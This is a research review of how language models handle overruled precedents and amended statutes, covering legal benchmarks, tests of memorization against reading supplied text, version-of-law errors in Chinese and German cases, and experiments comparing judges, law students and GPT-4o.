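Accuracy on the open question depended on when the court did the overruling, much more for GPT-5 than for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | 1810–1881 (17 pairs) | 1882–1953 (65 pairs) | 1954–2025 (154 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 72% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 25% | 39% |

GPT-5's 35% is based on only 17 pairs, so it has a margin of error of about 23 points either way. But GPT-5's 29-point fall from the modern to the middle period has a margin of about 14 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's differences between periods are all small enough to be due to chance.

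Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to training data that consist mostly of modern legal texts, which leaves models poorly prepared for archaic terms and old citation styles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are some evidence against this explanation, because the model did nearly as well on the same old opinions as on the new ones. The old language therefore cannot be an obstacle for every model, though GPT-5 may handle it less well.

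Recall would also make modern cases easier. Textbooks, news reports and encyclopedias discuss *Payne* far more than an overruling from 1870, and the question gives the name and citation of the overruling case, so a model that remembers the case could answer without reading the opinion. If this explanation is right, GPT-5 reads old opinions rather badly and gets many modern answers from memory.

Length probably has the opposite effect, because modern Supreme Court decisions tend to come with long concurrences and dissents, while many 19th-century ones are short. If long texts were the main difficulty, models should have done worse on modern cases. Zhang and colleagues did not break the scores down by length, so this is a guess. The number of overruled cases per decision may also differ between periods, and an answer that misses any of them counts as wrong.

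Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady accuracy across two centuries could come from reading older English well or from having memorized the list behind the dataset. That list is public and pairs each overruling case with the case it overruled, for every period, so a model that had learned it would do as well on the old pairs as on the new ones.

Testing more real cases would not settle whether models read the opinions or recall the outcomes, because the properties that need separating occur together. A famous overruling is usually recent and in modern English, and the judges discussed it at length because it was significant. A simple first check would be to ask the questions without the opinions, much like removing the statute from the SARA prompts. If GPT-5 still named most of the modern cases, its score of 82% would be weak evidence that it reads the opinions.

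A stronger check would alter the opinions. A researcher could edit *Payne* so that the court overrules another case it cites and leaves *Booth* in place. A model would name the other case if it used the edited text, but *Booth* if it relied on recall. Editing opinions from 1870 in the same way would show whether the language of that time makes them harder for a model to interpret when it can't rely on recall.

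### New names for old precedents

*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) altered real opinions and found evidence against memorization. It used CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions made from American judgments. Each question shows a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model picks the missing holding from five options.

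Arvin had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the passages with invented case names and citations but the same legal reasoning. The median passage changed by 91 characters, or about 10% of its text. GPT-4o's macro F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, went from 0.744 on the original 5,314 questions to 0.728 on the rewritten ones, and it gave the same answer to both versions of 88% of the questions. Its score should have dropped sharply if it had been relying on a remembered link between a case's name and its holding.

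This is good evidence that GPT-4o did not simply look up holdings by case name. It is weaker evidence against recall in general, because about 90% of each passage stayed the same. A model trained on the opinion might recognize the passage by the reasoning in it, and many other judgments describe the same holding in similar words. Arvin calls his experiment inconclusive.

Even the small loss is hard to attribute to memory, because mistakes in the alterations could also lead a careful reader to get a few answers wrong. In Arvin's published example, GPT-4o-mini moved a federal appeals decision to the Pacific Reporter, which covers state courts in the western United States, but still described it as the ruling of a federal circuit.

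Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, made a similar change, but to test whether a model's answer depends on the authority it cites. In 30 CaseHOLD questions for each model, they replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe". Open models of modest size then chose a different holding in 0.0% to 21.7% of the questions. To Sadhu and colleagues, this low rate suggests that naming an authority is poor evidence that the answer depends on it.

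Arvin found the same kind of stability reassuring, and for CaseHOLD his reading is the better one. The surrounding passage determines which holding fits, so a lawyer should make the same choice even if the case name is replaced with "Doe v. Roe". Changing the name can reveal memory tied to it, but to test whether a model follows precedent, a researcher has to change the earlier court's decision.

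### Past decisions with reversed outcomes

The closest experiment of this kind concerns customer refunds and claims. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models a written policy, a new request and three similar past cases with their recorded decisions. They then reversed those decisions and changed nothing else. The requests were close calls that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had sometimes approved and sometimes denied when given no past cases.

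In one example, a customer wants a refund for a co-op game after an update removed the co-op mode. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours, and this customer has played for three, so the refund is discretionary. In six attempts under each condition, DeepSeek never approved the request when the past cases were marked "deny" and always approved it when the same cases were marked "approve". Across 65 requests under nine real policies, paraphrased by the researchers, changing the past outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7.

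The models should arguably have resisted the reversed records, since the prompt told them to decide by applying the written criteria. Human annotators checked 20 of the past cases and agreed every time with the decision the case author had considered right. The reversed records were therefore mostly wrong under the policy, but they still influenced the models' decisions. A common-law judge, by contrast, has to follow a binding precedent even if the judge thinks it is wrong. The result does suggest that earlier decisions affect what models decide, which is a precondition for following precedent.

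Past cases had more influence when they closely resembled the request, as precedents do in law. In a separate run, reversing the decisions in the past cases changed DeepSeek's approval rate by 43 points when those cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy.

The facts of the past cases had their own effect, which complicates tests of precedent. When Yao and colleagues showed the past cases without any decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial. Perhaps three hours of play looks worse next to three customers who played for less than two. The effect was about the same size whether human annotators thought the request itself deserved approval or denial, so it does not seem to be a correction toward the right answer.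 Adding a later case to a prompt may therefore change a model's answer by providing a comparison, even if the case has no legal effect.

### Misleading authority

A lawyer also has to judge whether to trust a source that looks authoritative. Molfetta and colleagues, whose altered EU acts led models to wrong answers, give an example that closely resembles partial overruling. Two EU regulations from 1983 set catch quotas for fish. The newer one repealed the earlier rules for saithe only, and herring stayed under a separate regulation. The altered version adds the word "uniform" to the new regulation's title, adds a clause applying the regulation to all fishing voyages, and moves the text that preserves the herring rules elsewhere. A reader would naturally conclude that the repeal covers both fish, which is wrong under the real law.

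Questions about repeals showed some of the largest drops in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.8% of them correctly with the real acts and 7.1% with altered ones. Its accuracy fell less, from 96.5% to 44.2%, on questions about acts that extend the application of another act.

The same study suggests that strong recall does not reliably protect a model from misleading passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 86.9% of a set of medical questions correctly without documents, but only 18.8% with misleading passages. GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy fell less, from 84.1% to 54.8%. However, some of the alterations changed details about the patient, so a different answer may occasionally have been reasonable.

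An authoritative record can also mislead models by omitting information. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models used a record of replaced documents to check whether a cited document was still in force. They did almost perfectly when the record was correct. When the researchers removed some replacements from it, the models caught markedly fewer outdated citations than when they had only the texts. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete reversed most of this decline in three of the four models. A citator that misses an overruling could have the same effect on a model that reads both the citator and the cases.

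Models readily defer to text in the prompt, so they may easily accept that a court has overruled a precedent. Rejecting an overruling that has no legal effect is probably harder.

### One set of facts and four conditions

Omar's case can test both. The prompt describes the fictional country's courts, which have the same ranks and powers as those in the simplified picture of England and Wales. It also states that Omar is suing in a county court, that the hotel took every reasonable precaution, and that the decisions supplied are the only relevant law. Every version of the prompt includes *Marsh*, and three add a decision from 2019.

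| Decision from 2019 | Must the hotel pay Omar? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| The Supreme Court overrules *Marsh* and requires carelessness | No |
| The High Court declares *Marsh* overruled and requires carelessness | Yes |
| The Supreme Court rules for a hotel because the guest refused a free locker | Yes |

The answer should change only if the Supreme Court overrules *Marsh*. The High Court ranks below the Supreme Court and cannot overrule *Marsh*, so its decision to do so is *per incuriam*. Under the definitions of Di Florio and colleagues, a county court may not simply ignore a *per incuriam* decision by a higher court. But *Marsh* also binds the county court and prevails because it comes from the highest court.

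The 2019 decisions are similar on purpose. They have the same date, and the hotel wins in all of them. The High Court uses the same words that the Supreme Court uses to overrule *Marsh*. The table shows how a model would score if it used a shortcut.

| Way of answering | Correct answers out of four |
|---|---|
| Always follow *Marsh* | 3 |
| Follow the newest decision | 2 |
| Follow the highest court's newest decision | 3 |
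| Drop *Marsh* if any court declares it overruled | 3 |

Three of the four shortcuts score 75%, including one that ignores every later decision. It is therefore better to count a set of facts as solved only if the model gets all four versions right. A model that guessed would do so for about one set in 16. The pattern of errors then shows which shortcut a model may be using.

As with the notice periods in the lease example, the rule should change in both directions, so in half of the sets the old rule should require carelessness and the new one should not. The results of Yao and colleagues suggest another control, a 2019 decision in which a hotel wins on an unrelated issue, such as its car park. This would show whether the mere presence of a later win for a hotel makes the model less likely to rule for Omar.

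Further versions could test finer points of the doctrine. If the Supreme Court overruled *Marsh* only for cash and jewellery, Omar would still get the price of his coat. Testing revival would need different facts, in which the Court of Appeal overrules a High Court precedent, disregarding the Supreme Court. These versions are harder to read, and lawyers would need to check them and might disagree about some of the answers.

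No published study appears to have tested language models with invented overruling decisions. Yao and colleagues reversed the outcomes of past cases, but the refund desks in their study have no hierarchy of courts and no power to overrule. The fictional legal systems in CL-bench include precedents, but its published scores do not give separate results for any questions about overruling. Researchers have already varied precedents in experiments with human judges.

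### An invented overruling of a real precedent

Because *Marsh* is invented, Omar's test cannot show whether a model can stop applying a precedent it has learned well. A researcher would need a real precedent and an invented overruling to test that.

*Hertz* would be a suitable precedent to alter. In the LegalBench example, BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas and has its senior officers in California. If the prompt states that the US Supreme Court has overruled *Hertz* and that a company's principal place of business is now the state where it sells the most, the right answer changes from California to Texas. If a model solves Omar's case but still answers "California", interference from *Hertz* is a plausible cause, provided the two questions are about equally hard.

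The wording of the prompt matters more here than in the hotel example. The Supreme Court has not overruled *Hertz*, and a careful assistant should question a client's claim that it has. Without an instruction to treat the overruling as real, the answer "California" could reflect good judgment. A researcher could run the question both ways, once as a stipulated change in the law and once as a client's unsupported claim. A model that answered "Texas" both times would be following whatever it was told. If it answered "California" both times, it would be relying on what it remembers, or at least applying the law as it was.

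## Real amendments and which version of the law applies

Courts often decide a case years after the events, and the legislature may have amended the statute in the meantime. The version in force at the time of the events usually still governs, so a model that always applies the newest version will get such cases wrong.

Real amendments are useful evidence because no experimenter wrote them and people rely on them. But nobody controls how much a model has read about an amendment, so errors are harder to explain than with a statute that researchers have edited.

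### Why the newest law can be the wrong one

Under the principle of non-retroactivity, the law in force when events happen generally governs them. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from Germany. In March 2017, a police officer stopped a driver who smelled of alcohol and ordered a blood sample, although a judge was available to authorize it. At the time, police could order a sample themselves only if waiting for a judge would endanger the investigation. An amendment that took effect on August 24, 2017, removed that condition for certain traffic offences, including drunk driving, so an officer who did the same thing a year later would have been allowed to order the sample.

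| Date of the order | Rule in force | Was the order lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| March 3, 2017 | A judge must authorize the sample unless the delay would endanger the investigation | No |
| March 3, 2018 | The police may order the sample themselves | Yes |

A court that hears both cases in 2019 must apply a different version of the same section to each. A model that always applied the newest version would wrongly classify the first order as lawful, and a model that had no training data on the amendment would wrongly classify the second as unlawful.

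Legislatures and courts often use transitional rules to settle which version of a law governs which events. Justia's *CA Prob Code § 20201* (2020) contains a simple example, in which a chapter of California's probate code on dividing up a tax does not apply if the person who left the property died before January 1, 1987.

Other transitional rules require more than comparing two dates. China's Civil Code took effect on January 1, 2021, replacing separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage, inheritance and other civil matters. According to Conventus Law (2021), the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, decided that the old law governs facts from before that date, but that the Code applies if those facts continue after it. The Code therefore governs a dispute over a 2022 delivery under a long-term supply contract that two companies signed in 2019.

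New law can also apply to events that ended before it took effect. The Supreme People's Court's *Several Provisions on the Temporal Effect of the Company Law* (2024) apply the old law to earlier facts by default but list exceptions where applying the new law better serves that law's purpose. Under one exception, shareholders whom a company failed to notify of a meeting can use the new law to have the meeting's resolution cancelled if they ask a court within a year of the resolution, even if the meeting took place before the new law took effect.

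### Judgments under the Chinese Civil Code

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose the right version of the law in real disputes. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The court had applied the Civil Code in half of them and a statute that the Code replaced in the other half. The model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that apply. The correct answers were the provisions the court had cited.

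The score for each case is

provisions named in the right version / provisions named by the court, the model or both

Suppose the court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law. A model that cites one of them correctly but gives the Code's version of the other scores 1/2. If it also cites an irrelevant third provision, its score drops to 1/3.

Huang and colleagues ran nine models on samples of 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases, four times each. The last column of the table shows results for prompts with a short reminder to pay attention to the timing of events and to retroactivity.

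| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

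Without the reminder, every model did far worse on old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors, weighted by the number of laws a case required, came from using the Code where the court had used an earlier statute. The opposite mistake accounted for at most 14%.

Newer models do better on old-law cases than earlier models did, but all the newer configurations that Huang and colleagues tried still did worse on old-law cases than on new-law cases. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.41 on old-law cases and 0.68 on new-law cases at medium reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.32 and 0.72 at its highest effort.

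The gap is too large and consistent to be chance, but it probably overstates the harm to someone who relies on the answer. The Code kept much of the content of the earlier statutes, so a model can name the wrong version and still reach the right result. Huang and colleagues did not score whether the models correctly said who should win, and the share of cases in which using the wrong version would change the outcome is unknown. They also marked an answer as wrong if it cited both versions of a law. A lawyer might reasonably mention both, and Chinese courts may draw on the Code's more specific provisions when they explain a decision under the old law.

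### Whether the models knew the old law

Huang and colleagues tested the models' knowledge separately. Legal experts selected 100 pairs of provisions in which the Code had made an important change to the earlier rule. For example, if a sibling of the deceased died first, the Code lets that sibling's children inherit in the sibling's place. The earlier Succession Law gave this right only to descendants of the deceased's own children. In 50 questions drawn from these pairs, the models had to identify whether a provision came from the Code or the earlier statute. They got 88% to 100% right, and guessing would have scored 50%.

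Another 16 questions tested the transitional rules. Each described when an event happened and asked whether the Code or the old law applied. All nine models scored above 80%, but with so few questions, the margin of error for a score of 80% is about 20 points either way.

Huang and colleagues conclude from these results that missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. General reasoning ability doesn't seem to be the main limit either. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on old-law cases at every level of reasoning effort. The best score without a reminder, 0.29, came from the version of Qwen3-30B that answers without extended reasoning. The researchers think models have the necessary abilities but use the newer law by default, without checking whether it applies.

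The reminder supports this diagnosis. It raised Qwen3-80B's score from 0.03 to 0.39 without stating a rule for choosing a version or including any of the old provisions, so the model must already have been able to name many of the old laws. A longer hint that summarized non-retroactivity and its exceptions raised the score to 0.51, but some other models improved little or not at all beyond what they had gained from the reminder.

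Both hints also made four models that the researchers ran on their own computers less certain about the next word when writing about versions of the law. This fits the idea that the hints led the models to reconsider their choice, though the researchers acknowledge that it isn't proof.

Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases, which is a serious gap. A hint that only made models apply old statutes more often would also raise those scores, but it would lower scores on new-law cases. The longer hint included an instruction to consider whether the timing required the old law. Testing the same hints on new-law cases would show whether models had become better at choosing the right version or had only changed their default.

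### Remembering the text and dates of statutes

Recognizing a provision is easier than recalling it. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested recall with all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 dated versions, divided into 64,849 entries. In one task, the model received a provision's text and the version of the law, and had to give the provision's number. In another, it received the number and version and had to recite the text.

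Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best of ten models, gave the right article number only 58.8% of the time. Accuracy fell by about two-thirds on average when models also had to identify the paragraph. Xu and colleagues report that one of DeepSeek-R1's common errors was reciting a different version of the law from the one requested, often an outdated one.

Xu and colleagues also had the models analyze 254 cases that the Supreme People's Court had published as guidance for other courts, and another language model rated the analyses. Models that recalled statutes better tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.61 for recall of articles and 0.70 for recall of paragraphs. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Training on more Chinese legal text could also improve both recall and analysis without one causing the other.

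One clear exception was Doubao-1.5-Pro, which had the best recall of article numbers but came seventh in the ratings. Xu and colleagues conclude that good legal reasoning needs both accurate knowledge and general reasoning ability. The ratings are weak evidence of whether a model can find the outcome of a case, because the prompt included the court's ruling and the model only had to analyse the central dispute. The cases were also public, so contamination may have raised some ratings.

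Knowing a statute's history is another separate skill. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning scored highest, at 60.6%. Many errors concerned only the label that distinguishes one version from another, which GPT-5.4 often left out. When asked whether a named version was in force on the date, Gemini scored 92.9%. This fits the high scores on Huang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions and suggests that those questions overstate what models can recall unaided.

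### Ten cases on an Indian amendment

Huang and colleagues found that models favour newer law, but a smaller audit in India suggests the reverse. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Perplexity's free search service, and Meta AI through WhatsApp on 60 contract law cases. The last ten were about the Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018 and related developments. Before the amendment, Indian courts had discretion over whether to order specific performance, which requires a party to carry out its contract. The amendment made such orders the normal remedy, with some exceptions.

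On these ten cases, ChatGPT scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, compared with 88.3%, 76.7% and 68.3% over all 60 cases. John and colleagues propose that the models suffer from "precedent overfitting", meaning that the many older judgments in the training data outweigh the newer statute, which this report would call interference. They argue that the amendment is old enough to be in the training data, so its absence can't explain the errors.

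Ten cases are too few to support a strong claim of this kind. Seven correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. All three systems did somewhat worse on the ten amendment cases than on the other 50, but chance could explain each system's difference. Because the systems answered the same cases, a few difficult ones could have lowered all three scores. Each system got only one more case right on the preceding ten cases, which concern damages and contract terms, than on the amendment cases.

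The group of ten is also mixed. John and colleagues label one, on deadlines in property sales, a control case. In another, the correct answer is that the law is unsettled. The Supreme Court of India held in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, but withdrew that judgment in 2024. Meta AI treated the question as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10.

Some of the errors do not look like interference from the earlier law. In one case, a buyer hired someone else to complete a transaction after the seller broke the contract. Under the amended act, the buyer had to give at least 30 days' written notice before recovering the cost. Perplexity gave a notice period of seven days, which the researchers describe as non-existent.

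The audit gives better evidence of overconfidence. Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or 10 in all 19 of its wrong answers. But 14 of those were in the first 50 cases, so the overconfidence was not specific to the amendment. The prompt also told the systems to answer as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have encouraged high ratings.

John and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish why the errors happened. Their argument that ignorance didn't cause the errors also assumes that a model learns whatever is in its training data. Even when the training data includes an amendment, the model may not have learned the resulting text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites work in which language models had to merge published amendments into statutes, and produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

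### Ignorance of an amendment and failure to apply it

A model can get amended law wrong for at least three reasons. It may never have learned the amendment, it may misidentify which date matters, or it may recall the old rule too strongly. If a model wrongly calls the German blood sample of March 2018 unlawful, supplying more information in the prompt would help to find the cause.

| Cause of the error | No text supplied | New text and its starting date supplied | Prompt also states that the new text governs |
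|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the amendment | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Misjudges which date matters | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Recalls the old rule too strongly | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The table is a simplification. Text in the prompt often overrides what a model remembers, as the altered EU acts showed. A model that knew the amendment but recalled the old rule more strongly might therefore also give the right answer once it saw the new text. The test is clearest if the amendment is too recent for the model to have learned.

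Of these studies of real amendments, only the German one by Prior and colleagues supplied the text of the statutes in a controlled way. Huang and colleagues supplied transitional principles but no provisions, while Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested recall of statutes. John and colleagues tested Perplexity, which could look up the law online, but they did not control what it found.

Prior and colleagues used 312 questions about amendments to six German statutes. A language model wrote the candidate questions, and legal experts accepted fewer than half. They rejected questions whose answer was the same under both versions of the law, so the amendment should change the answer to every remaining question. For 115 questions, the right answer depended on an amendment that took effect after November 1, 2024, which the researchers treated as the end of the models' training data. In one,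 a tenant objects to a termination notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because a rule in force since January 1, 2025 no longer requires a signed letter.

The other questions required an older version. They appear in the table as the 113 questions about a single amended provision. The last column covers two systems that searched a database of German statutes and supplied only provisions in force on the date of the events.

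| Model | Version needed | No text | Web search | Text in force on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | New | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Old | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

The first two rows are good evidence that models fail on very recent amendments mainly because they lack the new text. Once they had it, they usually reached the right outcome, so the old rule did not generally prevent them from applying the new one. Training data could have covered some of these amendments before they took effect, but the scores without the text suggest that this helped little. Without the text, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases, but its legal reasoning was never fully correct. Prior and colleagues attribute the correct outcomes partly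 to guessing on yes-or-no questions.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the text. The prompt without provisions still included an instruction to rely only on the provisions supplied and to refuse if the information was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused to answer 22 of the 115 questions. Excluding those raises its score from 24% to 30%, which is still far below its score with the text.

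Interference did not necessarily cause the errors that remained when the system could search for the legal text. The model first had to identify the relevant statute, so a wrong choice could leave it without the provision it needed. This might explain part of DeepSeek's small gain on the older law. Even with the text, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave fully correct reasoning for only about half of the questions on new amendments.

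The results for older law are harder to interpret because the models may have known the old provision, the current one, both or neither. The systems also supplied only the version in force on the relevant date, so the models did not have to choose between versions. When Prior and colleagues turned off the date filter for some of the questions, accuracy fell substantially. Choosing the version may therefore have been a large part of the difficulty, though the unfiltered search may also have missed the right version. A test that always supplied both versions with their dates would distinguish between these explanations.

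Ordinary web search is a less reliable remedy because it can supply the wrong version of the law. With web search, the models in Prior and colleagues' study scored about 20 to 24 points higher on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones. Neither the models alone nor the date-filtered systems showed a significant difference between the two periods. In one example, Xu and colleagues asked Doubao for Article 11 of China's Administrative Litigation Law as of June 27, 2017, four days before a revision took effect. Even with web search, it returned a different provision.

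Training can make a model search by date more often. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) reports that search systems built on a language model tended to favour the law from around the end of the model's training data. Across a set of legal questions, these systems wrote between 97 and 227 queries that mentioned a time. After training that rewarded correct answers, the same underlying model wrote 502, without being told how to word its searches.

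## How lawyers, judges and lay people handle unfamiliar law

Non-retroactivity determines which version of a statute a court should use, but a judge may still use the wrong one. Asking whether a model changes its conclusions "as a lawyer would" is therefore ambiguous. The standard could be doctrine (what the law requires a judge to conclude) or practice (what trained people actually conclude when the law is unfamiliar to them).

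*Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) describes what legal doctrine requires of a judge, who has to pick the right country's law, prefer a special rule to a general one, separate the holding of a precedent from the court's other remarks, and apply the rules on who must prove what. A judge must also decide hard questions that a scholar may leave open. Doctrine doesn't always dictate the answer, because legislatures deliberately use words such as "reasonable" and "fair" to give courts discretion. Linna and Linna argue that rigid rule-following can't handle such words.

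What courts do in practice is harder to establish, because they don't decide the same case several times under different law. Researchers have had judges do so in simulated cases.

### The invented state of Franklin

The Multistate Performance Test, part of the bar exam in many US states, tests how well candidates work with unfamiliar law, though a newer exam is replacing it. Candidates receive a File, which contains the facts and a memo setting the task, and a Library of legal authorities. The test is set in the fictional state of Franklin, which has its own trial court, court of appeal and supreme court.

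The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the test, tells candidates in its *Instructions for Taking the MPT* (2023) that the cases in the Library may be real, modified or written for the exam. Candidates who recognize a case should not assume that it is exactly the one they know, and should read all the cases "as if they all were new to you". What they learned in law school provides general background, while the File and Library provide the specific materials. The prompt for SARA+ gave models much the same instruction by treating the supplied statute as controlling.

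Besides the correctness of the conclusion, the test's graders consider whether the answer carries out the task in the memo and how thorough and well organized it is. NCBE (2018) published point sheets describing the factual and legal points in each July 2018 task. One task, about an association of rugby owners and players, came with extracts from a treatise on corporations and a 1999 decision of the Franklin Court of Appeal. Some of the facts and authorities in a task may be irrelevant, so candidates have to decide what to leave out.

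Franklin's law is sometimes familiar to candidates. One task in NCBE's *MPT Summaries 2022* (2022) was to write a brief supporting a motion to sever. The task's Library contained excerpts from Franklin's rules of criminal procedure and evidence, which are identical to the federal rules. A candidate who remembered the federal rules could have written much of the answer without reading these excerpts closely.

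A good answer from a language model would be ambiguous for the same reason. A researcher could make the task more informative by preparing two Libraries that differ in one holding and checking whether the model's argument changes with the holding. A model's total score on the bar exam is no substitute, because the other parts of the exam require candidates to remember the law.

### Federal judges and an unfamiliar precedent

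In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave experienced US federal judges a simulated appeal from the international tribunal that tried war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The invitation, which appears in their *Online Appendix*, expressed the hope that the judges were completely unfamiliar with the applicable law. The judges had 50 minutes to read the materials and decide.

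The defendant was a general who had supplied an allied army in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and training, knowing that it was committing grave crimes against civilians. The trial court had sentenced him to 27 years in prison for aiding and abetting those crimes. The only legal question in his appeal was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at a crime. Both sides agreed that his help had not been specifically directed at the crimes, so he had to go free if the law required this.

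The researchers gave some judges *Vasiljević*, in which the tribunal's appeal judges had required specific direction, and gave others *Šainović*, in which the appeal judges had rejected that requirement. The same conduct therefore called for an acquittal under *Vasiljević* and a conviction under *Šainović*.

They also varied the defendant. One was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who went on to chair a party called United Serbia. The other was Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later helped lead a commission on reconciliation. What each man did afterward had no bearing on whether he had aided a crime.

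The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions. Spamann and Klöhn found that the share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants (p < .01). Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. People's stated reasons, like a model's chain-of-thought, may leave out what influenced the answer.

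With only 32 judges, the 45-point difference has a margin of error of about 30 points. The experiment could also have missed an effect of precedent as large as about 30 points.

In a larger experiment, *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave an appeal of this kind to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The precedent was unfavourable, favourable or strongly favourable to the defendant. They again found no effect of precedent, which makes small sample size a less likely explanation for the earlier result. They also found no difference between common-law and civil-law judges. With about 100 judges per version of the precedent, the margin of error for comparing two versions is about 14 percentage points.

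These results do not show that judges ignore binding law. In both experiments, the precedents were the same court's earlier decisions, which it may be free to overrule. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent in their first experiment as weak, and the briefs gave the judges reasons to set it aside. When the file contained *Vasiljević*, the prosecution argued that the defence had quoted it out of context. When it contained *Šainović*, the defence cited a dissenting judge who had said that the statement on specific direction was not relevant to the outcome of that case. On that view, the statement was not part of the holding.

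### GPT-4o in place of the judges

Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the first experiment with GPT-4o in *Judge AI*. They compared the model with the judges and with 91 students from elite American law schools. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) had tested those students on the same case in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* The later papers report 31 judges instead of 32.

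| Who decided | Did the precedent affect the decision? | Did sympathy for the defendant affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | No detectable effect | Yes, strongly |
| Law students | Yes, strongly | No clear effect |
| GPT-4o | Yes, strongly | No clear effect |

GPT-4o's result is better evidence of rule application than a correct answer to an ordinary legal question. The two precedents require opposite outcomes on the same facts, so a remembered outcome could fit only one of them. The model also did not imitate the published results for judges, because its decisions would then have varied with the defendant and not with the precedent.

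However, following a precedent in the prompt may require little legal skill. Each version of the appeal contained one recent decision on the disputed point, and one of the briefs said this decision had settled the point. Models also followed altered EU acts and refund cases that had been wrongly decided, so GPT-4o may simply have deferred to the most authoritative text it received. A third precedent could test this by mentioning specific direction only in a passing remark that clearly had no effect on the outcome. A model that followed this remark as closely as a holding would be deferring to text without weighing its authority.

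Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another prompt, told it to take sympathy into account. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Claude drafted a summary of the paper, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Posner and Saran lightly edited. The summary suggests that this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts with one model can't establish that. GPT-4o's training is at least as plausible a cause, and another model might respond differently.

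### One car accident under a rule and a standard

Unlike some precedents, certain legal rules leave almost no room for argument. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested whether judges follow the law more closely when it is a rule than when it is a standard. A rule makes the outcome depend on a definite fact, while a standard requires the judge to weigh several considerations.

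In one experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case with connections to two states. Each judge had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, which could affect whether the injured person's damages were capped. Wyoming courts follow a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If both parties live in the same state and the accident happens elsewhere, this standard will often favour the law of their home state.

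| Court hearing the case | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Probably Nebraska law | Probably Kansas law |

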